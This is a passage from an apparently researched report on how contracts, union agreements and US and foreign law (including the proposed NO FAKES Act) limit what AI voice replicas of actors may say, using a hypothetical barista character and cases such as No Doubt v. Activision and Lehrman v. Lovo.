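An actor who signs at the minimum gets somewhat under $10,000, before any benefit contributions, for everything the barista will ever say in that game. The union said that six times scale could come to about $6,000, which implies a session fee near $1,000 and a real-time minimum near $7,500. The companies' offer added the maximum bonus that the contract pays for working many sessions on one game. SAG-AFTRA and the companies had capped that bonus at $2,100 in 2017, and the increases that Frankfurt Kurnit reports bring it to $2,140. A famous actor can negotiate more, since the agreement requires the studio to bargain in good faith above the minimum.

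The minimum fee is also the same whatever the character talks about, so it gives a studio no reason to limit a barista character to talking about coffee. An actor with some bargaining power could change that by asking for a higher fee if the studio wants the character to talk about sex or politics.

### Finding out and getting a remedy

Within 90 days of a game's release, the studio must send the actor a report on how it used her replica. Frankfurt Kurnit says the report must identify the characters concerned and explain how the studio calculated her pay. The union hopes to use the reports to catch companies that don't comply, according to Slator.

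For pre-generated dialogue, the report is useful because the fee depends on the number of lines, and the actor can check one against the other. For real-time generation, there is no count to check. Under the companies' draft, a studio could report only the payment it had negotiated. After 90 days, an actor whose replica voices a barista could receive a report listing only that role and her payment of 7.5 session fees, both of which she already knew. Most of the barista's dialogue would not have been generated yet.

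The union also wanted a description of the use as well as the character, since actors cared less about "what the characters are like" than about what employers had them do. It wanted both the amount of material and the payment stated, because an actor can't judge a payment without knowing how much work it covers. The interim contract had gone furthest, requiring the studio to give the actor a copy of her character's lines or a list of shots. A studio couldn't supply every line from a live game, but it could send a sample of conversations, or those that players had reported. Neither side's May draft required this, and a studio that promised players not to keep transcripts might have little to send.

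An actor who discovers a problem can have the union take it to arbitration, a private hearing before someone both sides accept. The union and the companies had settled the procedure by 2 May 2025. They would agree on a list of arbitrators with relevant expertise, and if they couldn't agree on one for a particular case, they would take turns striking names until one was left. They would have 15 days from the demand to choose, and would share the cost. It is less certain that an actor could use this route for an ICDR. The union said in May that the companies didn't want ICDR disputes to go through its arbitration process, and the companies' last offer excluded ICDRs from most of the contract but made claims under the AI section arbitrable.

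The same clause limited the arbitrator to awarding money. The law firms' summaries of the final agreement don't cover remedies, but the limit probably remained, since both sides had accepted it and the companies repeated it in their last offer.

If so, it is a serious weakness for an actor who objects to what her character said. Money is a good remedy when a studio has generated 900 lines and paid for 300. When the barista has used a slur, the actor mainly wants the studio to stop it happening again, and perhaps to take her voice out of the game. An arbitrator could award her compensation but could not order either of these. Even if her consent lapsed because the use departed from the description, the studio would only have to pay her, and the character would stay in the game. The harm would also be hard to value, because the contract sets a rate for sessions but not for offensive lines.

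The companies have not made their reasons for the limit public. They may have feared an order to remove a voice from a finished game, much as they feared having to switch one off during a strike. Repeated awards might still persuade a studio to fix its filters, and an arbitrator could set an award large enough to hurt the studio financially. But an actor who needs a character silenced quickly would have to persuade the operator or try suing under a law outside the agreement.

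The interim contract had given the union stronger enforcement powers. If a studio materially broke its terms, the union could cancel the contract, withdraw its performers and picket without going to arbitration first. A large company was unlikely to accept that for a game that might take years and hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Instead, the two sides agreed to meet regularly during the 2025 contract's term to discuss enforcement, among other subjects. They can renegotiate the terms when that contract expires in October 2028, but the union says any consent to real-time speech that actors have given by then will remain in force.

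## What limits do other union agreements and private licences put on a replica's speech?

The 2025 video game agreement gives an actor little control over a talking character once she has signed. Some other union agreements and private licences give her more. What a replica may say depends mostly on whether the actor can rule out subjects in advance, whether she can hear a generated performance and reject it, whether she can end the licence, and whether the company must delete the voice model when the licence ends. Deletion matters because a company that keeps the model could use it again or have it stolen.

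### Replica Studios and the independent games agreement

In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA signed an agreement with Replica Studios, an Australian company that made AI voices for games, animation and online courses. The agreement let union members license a "digital voice double" through Replica for game developers to use. Actors had to consent and the uses had to be negotiated, and SAG-AFTRA said actors could also opt out of "continued use in new works". An actor could therefore keep her voice out of a developer's next game, but apparently could not remove it from one already on sale.

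Replica Studios closed on 30 June 2025 because it could not make a profit, according to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down*. It was looking for a buyer and told customers to download their data before it closed. That data presumably included generated speech, so customers may well still have lines in the actors' voices. The company had promised to honour actors' opt-outs, but a right to withdraw protects them much less if the company that granted it no longer exists. It is not clear what happened to the voice models.

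SAG-AFTRA's 2024 agreement for independent games covers actors who work directly for small studios. The union's bulletin for members, *A.I. for Interactive* (2024), explains that the studio owns any replica it makes in connection with the job. The studio must get the actor's consent for each project, and it cannot collect consent for later projects when it first hires her. She can therefore refuse a sequel, but she has no stated right to withdraw from a game she is already in.

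The agreement has stronger rules on prompts than the main 2025 agreement. A studio that wants to prompt an AI system with the name of an actor's character needs the actor's consent and must pay her at least the union minimum. That would have covered Juniper, the barista whose name alone could produce something like her actor's voice. But unlike the Replica Studios agreement, this one has no rules on storing replicas, so a studio still has a working model of an actor's voice if she turns down the sequel. On storage, the union referred members to state laws on personal information.

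### Why advertising has stricter terms

The 2025 Commercials Contract also requires a reasonably specific description, but it goes much further than the other agreements by defining what that means. The description must give an actor the kind of information she would get at casting and audition, such as scripts and storyboards (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

In the contract's example, an actor agrees that her replica may float to show how light a brand of yogurt is. The advertiser may then have the replica fly or ride a magic carpet, because those images also convey lightness. The advertiser needs a new description and new consent to use the replica for a voiceover, because the actor agreed only to appear on camera. Under this standard, the studio would have to show the barista's actor something like the character's instructions and some sample conversations.

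The contract also bars the advertiser from using a replica to make the actor appear nude, change her physical traits (including her accent), or create a performance that "could be offensive to a reasonable person", unless the description explicitly includes such content. Under the video game terms, by contrast, an actor who isn't told about swearing has no assurance that the character won't swear.

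This default does not cover everything an actor might refuse, such as a polite endorsement of the mayor, which a reasonable person could hear without taking offence. The gap matters less in advertising, where each description concerns a particular advertiser and product line, but an actor who voices a character that chats about anything would need to list such subjects separately.

An actor cannot veto a finished advert, although she can ask for a copy of any that uses her replica. She also has no general right to withdraw partway through, but her permission expires. An advertiser may normally run a commercial for up to 24 months, and may keep the replica only while it can still run a commercial made with it. Unless the actor agrees in writing to a longer period, the advertiser must then delete every copy of the replica and certify the deletion to her within 90 days. It can keep the finished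 adverts.

Advertisers could accept these terms partly because commercials already had scripts and expiry dates. The contract pays the actor 1.5 session fees for each commercial in which a replica performs. But if a coffee chain put the barista in its app to chat with customers, it would be much less clear what counted as one commercial, or what the company would send an actor who asked for a copy.

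### The script the actor has seen

SAG-AFTRA members ratified new film and television contracts on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The contracts run until 30 June 2030. One clarification in them comes closer to protecting particular words than anything in the games agreement.

Producers could already use a replica to alter a performance without asking the actor again, as long as the result stayed within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". A producer might have tried to satisfy this by writing a new script after filming. Under the new terms, "scripted" refers only to a script the actor received by the last day she performed the scene, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). So if an editor later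 decides that a detective should insult a witness, the producer must get the actor's consent for the new line.

The agreement also requires producers to get an actor's consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language, for productions that start filming from July 2027. Producers could previously do this without consent. The right to refuse helps because few actors could check lines dubbed into a language they don't speak, but consenting to dubbing still does not give them approval of the translation.

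In 2024 the union told members that if they consented to a replica before a strike, a producer could keep using it during the strike to the extent they had agreed. The 2026 agreement stops such use wherever consent is required and the actor could have refused to work, though an AI character in a released game may keep talking through a strike. The 2026 agreement also keeps a producer that sells a replica responsible for the actor's protections, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing. This would help an actor whose studio was sold, but might help little if the studio went bankrupt.

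Producers must now limit access to replicas and take reasonable steps to protect them, but the agents' summary does not mention a duty to delete them. They also need an "articulable business reason" for scanning an actor, but they do not have to volunteer it. In October 2026, SAG-AFTRA members also ratified new television animation contracts (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*), which matter more to voice actors. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) describes these contracts as expanding the AI terms.

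### Britain: signing everything away

Equity's *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting* (2026), a warning the British actors' union published on 23 October, describes a contract that fails on all four questions. The actor would assign all her rights in her voice and performance to the game's publisher. The publisher could train a speech model on her recordings and use them in any way, anywhere, forever, in return for a single fee. Equity pointed out that the voice could then express views she does not hold and "could have refused to say or perform in studio".

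By the argument from consent in an earlier section, signing such a contract is weak evidence that an actor has consented to every later use of her replica. The contract permits all uses without describing any of them, so she has little idea what she is agreeing to. She may still have no contractual right to object, which is why Equity wanted to reach members before they signed.

Equity also argued that people who accept such terms weaken the industry's resistance to AI. The argument has some merit, because a publisher that can easily find one actor willing to sign has little reason to improve its offer to the next. But Equity's warning cannot change the contract, and an actor with rent to pay may lose far more by turning the job down than the refusal seems to achieve.

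A child cannot weigh any of this, and the parent who signs is agreeing to the use of someone else's voice. In June 2026 the Agents of Young Performers Association, a British group, published an open letter about a major studio that refused to remove an AI clause from contracts for a long-running children's animation. More than 900 people signed it (Knapp, 2026, *UK Agents Condemn AI Clauses in Contracts for Child Voice Actors*). The agents objected to making a child's voice "a permanent commercial asset" before the child can decide.

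A studio would want such a clause because children's voices change, and a replica would let a character stay five years old for decades without recasting. As a teenager or adult, the performer could still hear their younger self say new things under a permission they never gave. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 film agreement bars producers from using a minor's replica to depict nudity or simulated sex. That ban is right, but it does not address the agents' concern about permanence. A better rule would end the permission when the child turns 18, unless the performer, now an adult, renews it.

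### What private licences offer

Most private licences are secret, but SAG-AFTRA has published the main terms of one. Narrativ is an online marketplace where union members license voice replicas for audio adverts. According to SAG-AFTRA, an actor can opt out of whole categories of advert when she joins. She can accept or decline each offer, which must identify the product and include a draft of the advert. If she leaves, Narrativ must delete both the replica and the recordings used to make it.

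| Agreement | Exclude subjects | Reject output | End the licence | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica Studios, 2024 | By negotiating each use | No known right | Opt out of new works | Storage rules; deletion unclear |
| Independent games, 2024 | Through the description | No | Refuse the next project | No |
| Commercials, 2025 | Offensive content excluded by default | No, but a copy on request | Permission expires | Yes, with a certificate |
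| Film and television, 2026 | Through the description | No, but alterations must keep to a script she has seen | Refuse the next project | No known duty |
| Narrativ | Yes, by category | Yes, advert by advert | Yes | Yes, including recordings |
| Game casting in Equity's warning, 2026 | No | No | No | No |

Narrativ is the only one of these that lets an actor approve particular words, which works because an audio advert is short and has a fixed script. The same system would not work for a talking character. If the barista's actor took ten seconds to approve each line, she could approve 2,880 in an eight-hour day, about as many as 58 players would hear at 50 lines each. She could reasonably insist on approving the character's standard greetings and any lines used in trailers, and then check a sample of the rest.

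Famous performers have more power to negotiate limits. Meta wanted the voices of particular celebrities, whereas a studio casting the part of a barista can usually find someone else. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), SAG-AFTRA told film and television actors that a producer may refuse to hire someone who won't consent to a replica. The Commercials Contract gives actors slightly more protection. If an advertiser first asks for consent on the day of the shoot and the actor refuses in good faith, it can drop her but must pay her for the day.

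A well-advised star can probably get a fixed term, a list of forbidden subjects and a fee large enough to hire someone to test the character regularly, while a working voice actor often gets the standard contract.

An actor's control over a replica's speech does not depend only on money and fame. An unknown actor on Narrativ can turn down each advert, while the stars whose voices Meta licensed had no practical way to approve what its assistant said. A star's lawyer can negotiate stricter limits, but a contract cannot guarantee that a language model's output will stay within them. Meta reportedly promised to keep those voices out of explicit conversations, but the promise did not hold in testing.

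### A clause a working actor could ask for

A useful clause for a talking character could fit on one page and would cover three things.

The list would name the excluded subjects, such as elections, gambling, sex, real products and the actor's own life. The operator would promise that the character will not discuss them, even when a user raises them. Narrativ's opt-outs already work this way for categories of advert, and the Commercials Contract excludes offensive material by default. A later section covers how well software can enforce such a list in conversation.

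The clause would also set a response time for complaints. The operator would name a person to contact, block the offending kind of reply within a day, and send the actor whatever record of the conversation it has within a week. If it missed the one-day deadline, it would switch the character to a stock voice until it had fixed the problem. None of the agreements above is known to include such a deadline. Advertisers have 90 days to certify deletion, which would be far too long for a slur. Epic's quick fix for Vader's swearing suggests that one day is a reasonable demand on a large operator, though a small studio might need longer.

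Finally, the actor could withdraw with 90 days' notice, or with none if the character had repeatedly broken the list. The operator would then replace her voice, delete the model and certify that it had done so. The actor would also name someone who could withdraw consent after her death. Narrativ already provides for withdrawal and deletion, and the Commercials Contract for the certificate. Applying these terms to a character in a game that people are still playing would be new.

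A studio would resist that part most, since it has paid for the voice and players may be attached to it. The actor could offer to repay part of her fee if she left within the first year without a breach, and let the studio keep any generated lines she had approved before release. The barista would then keep her original greeting but continue the conversation in someone else's voice.

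## What protection does US law give, and what would the NO FAKES Act add?

A performer whose contract has none of those terms must rely on the law. No federal statute gives Americans a general right over replicas of their voices, so most of her protection comes from the states. Some state laws void vague contract clauses, and others prohibit using a voice or face without permission. Both kinds of law are meant mainly for performers who never really agreed to a replica, and they do much less for an actor who licensed her voice and then heard a player trick the character into saying a slur.

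### When a vague clause fails

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, can make a replica clause unenforceable in a contract for someone's personal or professional services. The clause fails only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It lets a company create and use a replica of the performer's voice or likeness in place of work she would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
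3. She had neither a lawyer nor a union acting for her in the way the statute requires. A lawyer counts only if they negotiated the licence of her replica rights and the commercial terms appear clearly in a document she signed or initialled. A union counts only if its collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

New York's counterpart, which took effect at the same time, has the same three-part structure, and Illinois passed a similar law in 2024.

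Suppose the barista's actor signed a contract that lets the studio use a replica of her voice for "interactive dialogue in character" but doesn't describe the use any further.

The studio could argue, as it might under the union's game agreement, that the replica replaces no work. The statutes set no price for live speech, and such a price would weaken this argument. The actor could answer that the barista would have needed a voice even without the technology, and that the studio would have paid her to record at least some of the lines. A court would probably agree with her if the studio had already recorded her in the role.

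The description is the studio's bigger problem. The clause covers conversational speech by a voice that stays in role, but it leaves out the game, the subjects, the audience, the duration and the fact that software will write the lines. "Interactive dialogue" has also long meant recorded replies that players choose among, so an actor could in good faith read the clause as a promise of more recording sessions. The statutes don't define "reasonably specific", but this clause probably isn't. It would be more likely to qualify if the rest of the contract named the game and described the barista.

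In California, a clause that describes the intended uses poorly still holds if the uses are consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of what the performer recorded. If the actor recorded two thousand friendly lines about coffee, she might lose a challenge to a friendly reply about tea, but the studio could hardly defend a slur on that ground.

The third condition excludes many actors one might expect the law to help. If a lawyer negotiated an actor's replica licence and the actor initialled the terms, the vague clause stands, even if the lawyer focused entirely on the fee. Having an agent who is not a lawyer does not exclude an actor. A SAG-AFTRA member working under the 2025 game agreement cannot use the statute because that agreement addresses replicas, so she depends on the union's own consent terms. The statute mostly protects freelancers without a lawyer or such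 a union agreement, who may include some of the "independent professional actors" behind Epic's Fortnite characters.

Cancelling the clause doesn't by itself get the actor any money. It removes the studio's permission for the replica but leaves the rest of the contract in force. She must then sue over the use of her voice as though she had never agreed to it. In that lawsuit it would hardly matter that a player provoked the slur, because the studio had no permission for the barista's polite replies either. If the clause is valid, the statute gives her no claim against anyone, but she could sue the studio for breach of contract if the contract limited what the character could say.

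Two details of the California law could weaken it for talking characters. It covers contracts for services, so a performer who only licenses existing recordings may fall outside it. It also applies only to new performances "fixed" on or after 1 January 2025. In copyright law, a performance is fixed when someone records it in a lasting form. A studio might argue that a reply that one player hears once and nobody records is never fixed. Legislators almost certainly did not mean to exempt the speech that performers control least, but the wording allows the argument.

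### Rights in a voice or face

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect in July 2024. It added voice to the state's right of publicity and defined it to include a simulation, as long as listeners can readily identify the person. Anyone who makes a performer's voice available to the public, knowing that she did not authorise the use, is liable to her, as is anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. The act exempts news, commentary, satire and similar uses as far as the First Amendment protects them.

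California's AB 1836 extends the state's protection of dead performers to films and other expressive works. The earlier law exempted these works and mostly covered products and advertising. Since January 2025, anyone who puts a replica of a dead performer in such a work has needed consent from the holders of the performer's rights. The penalty is at least $10,000, and protection lasts for 70 years after death. James Earl Jones's family publicly supported the Fortnite Vader, so it would be hard for them to use this law to challenge the character's existence.

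Illinois has amended its publicity statute to cover digital replicas. Arkansas and Montana passed their own laws in 2025, and New York tightened its rules on the commercial use of dead people's likenesses in December of that year. A much older New York privacy law forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent.

These laws all concern permission to use a voice, and none requires permission for particular sentences. They would probably apply this way if a player provoked a slur from a licensed replica.

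| Law | Claim against the operator | Claim against the player |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Only if the line falls outside her permission and the operator knew | Possible if the player posts a clip knowing she never authorised it |
| California, living performers | Only if the operator knowingly went beyond her consent | Unlikely, since the player isn't selling or advertising anything |
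| California, AB 1836 | Unlikely if the rights holders agreed to the replica | Possible for a posted clip, unless it counts as commentary or satire |
| Illinois, as amended | Only if the use was unauthorised and the operator knew | Possible if the player knowingly posts an unauthorised clip |
| New York, living performers | Only if the use goes beyond her written consent | Unlikely, for the same reason as in California |

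The owner of a character cannot give permission on the actor's behalf. In the 1990s, Host International opened airport bars modelled on the television comedy *Cheers*, under a licence from Paramount, which owned the show. The bars had two animatronic customers resembling the characters Norm and Cliff. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played them, sued because the robots looked like the actors too. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the actors had not lost the rights in their own likenesses by playing characters that someone else owned. By the same reasoning, Disney's ownership of Vader would not give it the right to use Jones's voice.

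### The band that sang the wrong songs

One older case comes close to the problem of a player prompting a character to say unapproved words. The rock band No Doubt licensed its members' likenesses to Activision for *Band Hero*, a 2009 music game, and Activision captured their appearance and movements during a day in a studio. The contract allowed their avatars to perform no more than three No Doubt songs.

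About two weeks before the release, the band learned that players could unlock the avatars and make them perform any of the game's more than sixty songs. Players could also use one band member without the others, or have the bassist, Tony Kanal, sing in someone else's voice. Activision had hired actors to impersonate the band for these extra performances. It refused to remove the feature because it had already finished programming the game.

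No Doubt sued, alleging breach of contract and violation of the right of publicity. Activision argued that the First Amendment protected the game as creative expression. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a California appeals court applied the state's "transformative use" test, which compares how much a work adds creatively with how much it relies on the celebrity's likeness. The avatars were literal recreations of the band doing what had made it famous, so the court let the case continue. The parties settled in 2012, before trial.

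The band had a viable claim against Activision, even though the players chose the songs, because its agreement to appear in the game did not cover the new performances. An actor could make the same argument if a studio licensed the barista's voice for chat about coffee and added a button that let players make her sing.

A slur differs from the songs, however, because Activision deliberately built the unlocking feature, while Epic instructed Vader not to use offensive words. The comparison with *Band Hero* is stronger if an operator knows about a trick that gets around such an instruction and doesn't fix it. It is also unclear how the transformative use test would apply to a fictional role. *Band Hero* showed No Doubt as themselves, whereas a studio could claim that the barista is its own creation. The actor would answer that the studio copied her voice as closely as it could.

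### The voices that Lovo sold

Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors who sold recordings through Fiverr, a website for freelance work. According to their lawsuit, anonymous buyers paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings they said were for academic research, and paid Sage $400 for recordings they said were test scripts for radio adverts. The buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic speech, and the actors later discovered that Lovo was offering customers copies of their voices under invented names.

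In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal judge in New York dismissed the plaintiffs' federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, including the one over the cloned voices themselves. Copyright in a recording doesn't stop someone from making new sounds that imitate it. The judge allowed the contract claims to proceed, along with claims under New York's privacy and consumer protection laws. The judge was ruling on the legal basis of the complaint, and did not decide what Lovo had done or what it owed.

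Although Lovo's customers chose the words, the actors could still pursue the company that supplied the voices. They were in a better position than a performer who has licensed a replica, because they had agreed only to a recording. Still, the judge treated the assurances that buyers gave before the recording as possible contract terms, so a performer whose studio promised in an email that her character would never discuss politics has reason to keep that email. The trademark ruling is less encouraging for little-known actors, though a celebrity whose voice itself suggests an endorsement would probably have a better argument.

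### What the NO FAKES Act would protect

Senators released a first draft of a national replica law in 2023. The current version is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), led by Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Marsha Blackburn. It would give everyone, famous or not, a property right to authorise the use of digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness.

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. It must be in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission in which the person didn't perform, or in which someone has materially altered the fundamental character of the performance. Because the definition covers transmissions, an AI character's live reply can count even if nobody saves it. The definition excludes ordinary remixing and remastering by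 the copyright holder.

The NO FAKES Act, as introduced in May 2026, made people liable for a replica "that was not authorized". In June, the Senate Judiciary Committee changed this to a replica "the use of which was not authorized". Under the earlier wording, a studio with permission to make an actor's replica could argue that no use of it broke the law. The amendment makes that argument much harder, because permission to make a replica no longer seems to cover every use.

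Making a replica would not by itself violate the NO FAKES Act, which covers only certain tools and the replicas that somebody makes available to the public. A studio would not violate the act if it built a model of an actor's voice without asking her and kept it on a server.

Under the NO FAKES Act, a licence from a living adult would have to be in writing, carry the performer's own signature, and describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. It could last no more than ten years, so if the barista's actor signed a perpetual licence, only the first ten years would be valid. The performer could not assign the right itself during her lifetime, so she could not sign away everything, as the game contract that alarmed Equity in October would have required. Creditors could not take the right from her in a bankruptcy either.

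The NO FAKES Act would limit a licence from a performer under 18 to five years, end it on the performer's eighteenth birthday if that came sooner, and require a court to approve it. These rules would answer much of the British agents' objection to permanent AI clauses for child actors.

These conditions would not apply to a licence governed by a collective agreement that addresses replicas. This exception is mostly sensible, because a union can bargain for more suitable terms. But SAG-AFTRA has said that consent to real-time generation in video games lasts in perpetuity. Under the bill, a non-union performer could therefore regain control of her voice after ten years, while a union performer might never do so.

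The bill is also unclear about what happens when a licence ends, which the drafters could have settled in a sentence. It would let a company go on using a replica that is already in a recording, audiovisual work or transmission, as long as the company follows the terms of the old licence. This is clear enough for a film or a set of pre-generated lines. But if a game character generates new lines as people play, the studio could claim that the released game already contains the replica, so the character may keep generating them. I expect a court would side with the performer, because the bill defines a replica as a representation in a particular work or transmission, and a reply that didn't exist when the licence ended can't have been in one.

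After a performer's death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could renew it every five years, up to 70 years in total, if they showed that authorised public use was continuing. Continuing to sell a film in which the voice is recognisable would be enough. Jones's family could therefore hold the right until September 2034, and probably until 2094, since the *Star Wars* films are likely to stay on sale. The ten-year limit on licences would also help families. If an actor signed one at 91 and then died, the relatives could decide whether to renew it when it expired.

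### A provoked slur under the bill

Suppose that Congress had passed the bill before the barista's actor signed her licence, and that a player then gets the character to say a slur. To win against the operator, she would have to show that:

1. the voice is readily identifiable as hers;
2. the slur was an unauthorised use of the replica;
3. the operator knew the use was unauthorised, or deliberately avoided knowing;
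4. the operator did not act as soon as it feasibly could once it knew.

The first step may be easier than it sounds for an actor whom few players could name. The amended bill exempts a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who isn't publicly known or whose voice has no commercial value, but a voice model trained on her recordings would not resemble her by coincidence.

The second step depends on the licence. If it described a gentle game without offensive language, she can argue that it did not cover the slur. If it described only "interactive dialogue in character", she might challenge the licence for lacking a reasonably specific description. The bill also counts a company as a "right holder" if it has acquired the power to authorise uses of someone's voice, so a studio whose licence gave it that power might argue that its own authorisation covered the line.

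Most claims would probably fail at the third or fourth step. An operator that has never heard about the slur doesn't know of an unauthorised use, and one that fixes the problem quickly is protected. Epic fixed Vader's swearing within 30 minutes, which would very likely have protected it. An operator that received the actor's complaint and left the trick working would face much greater legal risk. The bill encourages quick repairs but gives operators little reason to test a character before release.

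She would have no claim against the player for a private conversation, because nobody made the slur available to the public. If the player posted the recording knowing that the use was unauthorised, she could sue the player for $5,000 or her actual losses. She could also get a subpoena to identify the player. The player might argue that the clip was satire or commentary, or that the operator's terms allowed people to share recordings of the game.

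The NO FAKES Act's remedies are better than those in the union's game agreement, under which an arbitrator can probably award only money. Under the bill, a court could order the operator to stop. A company that isn't an online service would owe at least $25,000 "per work", plus the performer's legal costs. The bill leaves open whether the game is one work or each reply is a separate one. If the game is one work, the minimum would be about three times what a union actor gets for licensing her voice to it, no matter how many slurs the character said.

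### Tools, platforms and parody

Under the NO FAKES Act, a company would be liable for a product that is primarily designed to copy specific people without permission, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A model of one *Skyrim* actor's voice, shared without her consent, would fit this description much better than ElevenLabs' whole service. A company that sells a general voice generator would not be liable merely because customers make unauthorised replicas with it.

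Sites that mainly host users' uploads would have to remove an unauthorised replica after the performer notified them, and block matching copies uploaded later. The amended text's definition of uploads excludes material that players generate or customise within a video game, so a game such as Fortnite would probably not have to block copies, but a video site hosting clips of it would. Platforms could not rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for their users' content, because the bill counts as an intellectual property law.

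The NO FAKES Act's exceptions would cover replicas in genuine news reports, documentaries and biographical works, replicas used for commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, and "fleeting or negligible" uses. None would apply to sexually explicit depictions. An operator might argue that one slur among millions of replies is fleeting. The actor could respond that the exception concerns how much of the replica a work uses, and that the barista character speaks in her voice all day.

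A label would not be a defence. In a case over Meta's unlicensed celebrity chatbots, a court would look at whether a bot was actually a parody, which would be hard to show for one that insisted it was Taylor Swift.

### What would happen to state law

The NO FAKES Act would override state claims over replicas in expressive works, except those under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025. The exception would preserve the ELVIS Act, and also AB 1836, which took effect one day before the cutoff. Newer laws, including those from Arkansas and Montana, could lose much of their effect on games and films. States could still regulate sexually explicit and election-related replicas.

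The contract statutes should survive, since California's and New York's were also in force by then. For an unrepresented actor, the state statute could cancel a vague clause, and the federal right would give her grounds to sue in any state. But performers would lose the chance to persuade a state legislature to go further, for instance by requiring an operator to switch off a voice after repeated slurs. That loss matters because the states have moved faster than Congress.

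### The arguments for and against

Supporters want a single national right instead of differing state laws. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, stresses the threat from scammers and online predators as well as the protection of performers. The RIAA, the recording industry's trade body, welcomed the committee vote in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). S&P Global (2026) describes a coalition of Hollywood, record companies and major technology firms behind the bill. Technology firms may like its protection for general-purpose tools, and a national rule is simpler for them to follow.

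Free-speech critics worry mainly about content removals. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of replicas. The bill's text gives some support to that concern. A platform that ignores a valid notice risks damages, which can reach $750,000 per work if it has not made a good-faith effort to comply with the act, but it has little to lose by removing a lawful parody. To have the parody restored, the person who posted it must sign an objection in front of a notary and then wait at least 14 days.

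The drafters of the NO FAKES Act tried to deter bad complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a replica as unauthorised would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. A registered platform that reasonably believes a clip isn't a replica would owe only actual damages if it was wrong. These provisions should discourage the worst abuse, but a platform handling thousands of notices a day will still find it easier to delete the clips.

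The fee rules also give small satirists reason for concern, because a performer who wins can recover legal fees, but a satirist who wins can do so only if the performer sued in bad faith. A satirist with a good parody defence might therefore take the clip down to avoid paying a lawyer. Letting any successful defendant with a parody defence recover fees would reduce that pressure without much harm to performers like the barista's actor, whose complaints have little to do with satire.

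C4IP's *Fact Check* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stronger intellectual property rights, responded to critics of an earlier version of the act by arguing that it would protect innovation. That seems right at least for licensed voices, because a company paying for replicas would have less to fear from competitors who take them for free. The argument doesn't address the worry that a satirist's video could be deleted.

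### Where the bill stands

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June 2026 by a unanimous voice vote, according to Donaldson (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt still had concerns about the First Amendment, and that Alex Padilla, a Democrat, had concerns about the obligations on digital platforms.

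On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz did. *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), a Raw Story article relaying a Politico report, says he questioned whether the bill might cover the AI images that President Trump shares or satire from sites like The Onion. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". An earlier attempt to include it in a larger package on state AI laws and children's online safety had failed.

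The bill has not become law. If the Senate and the House do not both pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce a new bill and take it through committee again. They would have to do so without Blackburn, who will leave the Senate after winning Tennessee's governorship (Motycka, 2026, *Republican Marsha Blackburn Wins Governor's Race*). The sponsors could avoid a separate vote by attaching the text to a large year-end bill, but they would still need the agreement of the congressional leaders who decide what goes in.

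Even if the bill passed in the last days of this Congress, it wouldn't take effect until 180 days later, around the beginning of July. It wouldn't cover conduct under a licence signed before it became law, so most of what Vader and the 36 Fortnite characters say would probably be exempt. Their performers might still have a claim over a line the old licence didn't cover, so the wording of those private contracts would matter as much as it does now.

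## What protection do laws outside the United States give?

Most American law on replicas concerns whether a company had permission to use a voice. Many other countries also recognise a performer's right to object when someone distorts their performance, which seems closer to the complaint of the barista's actor. Lawyers call this a moral right because it protects a person's connection to the work rather than their income from it. But the right protects performances, so it is hard to apply to a slur the actor never performed.

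### The right to object to distortion

Two treaties contain this right, both negotiated at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The 1996 treaty on performances covers live sound and sound recordings. The Beijing Treaty of 2012 covers performances recorded with moving images, such as films. Under Article 5 of the Beijing Treaty, whose text WIPO publishes, a performer can object if two things are true:

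1. Someone has distorted, mutilated or otherwise modified the performer's live or recorded performance.
2. The change would harm the performer's reputation, taking account of the nature of audiovisual recordings.

The 1996 test is the same without the allowance for audiovisual recordings.

Performers keep their moral right even after they transfer their economic rights, such as copying and distribution. Countries may give a film's producer those economic rights once the performer agrees to be recorded. After the performer's death, the people named in national law can usually exercise the moral right for as long as the economic rights last. In principle, then, an actor who signed the game contract that alarmed Equity could still object to a distortion. But neither treaty rules out waivers, and British law lets performers waive the right in writing, so a publisher can add a waiver to the contract.

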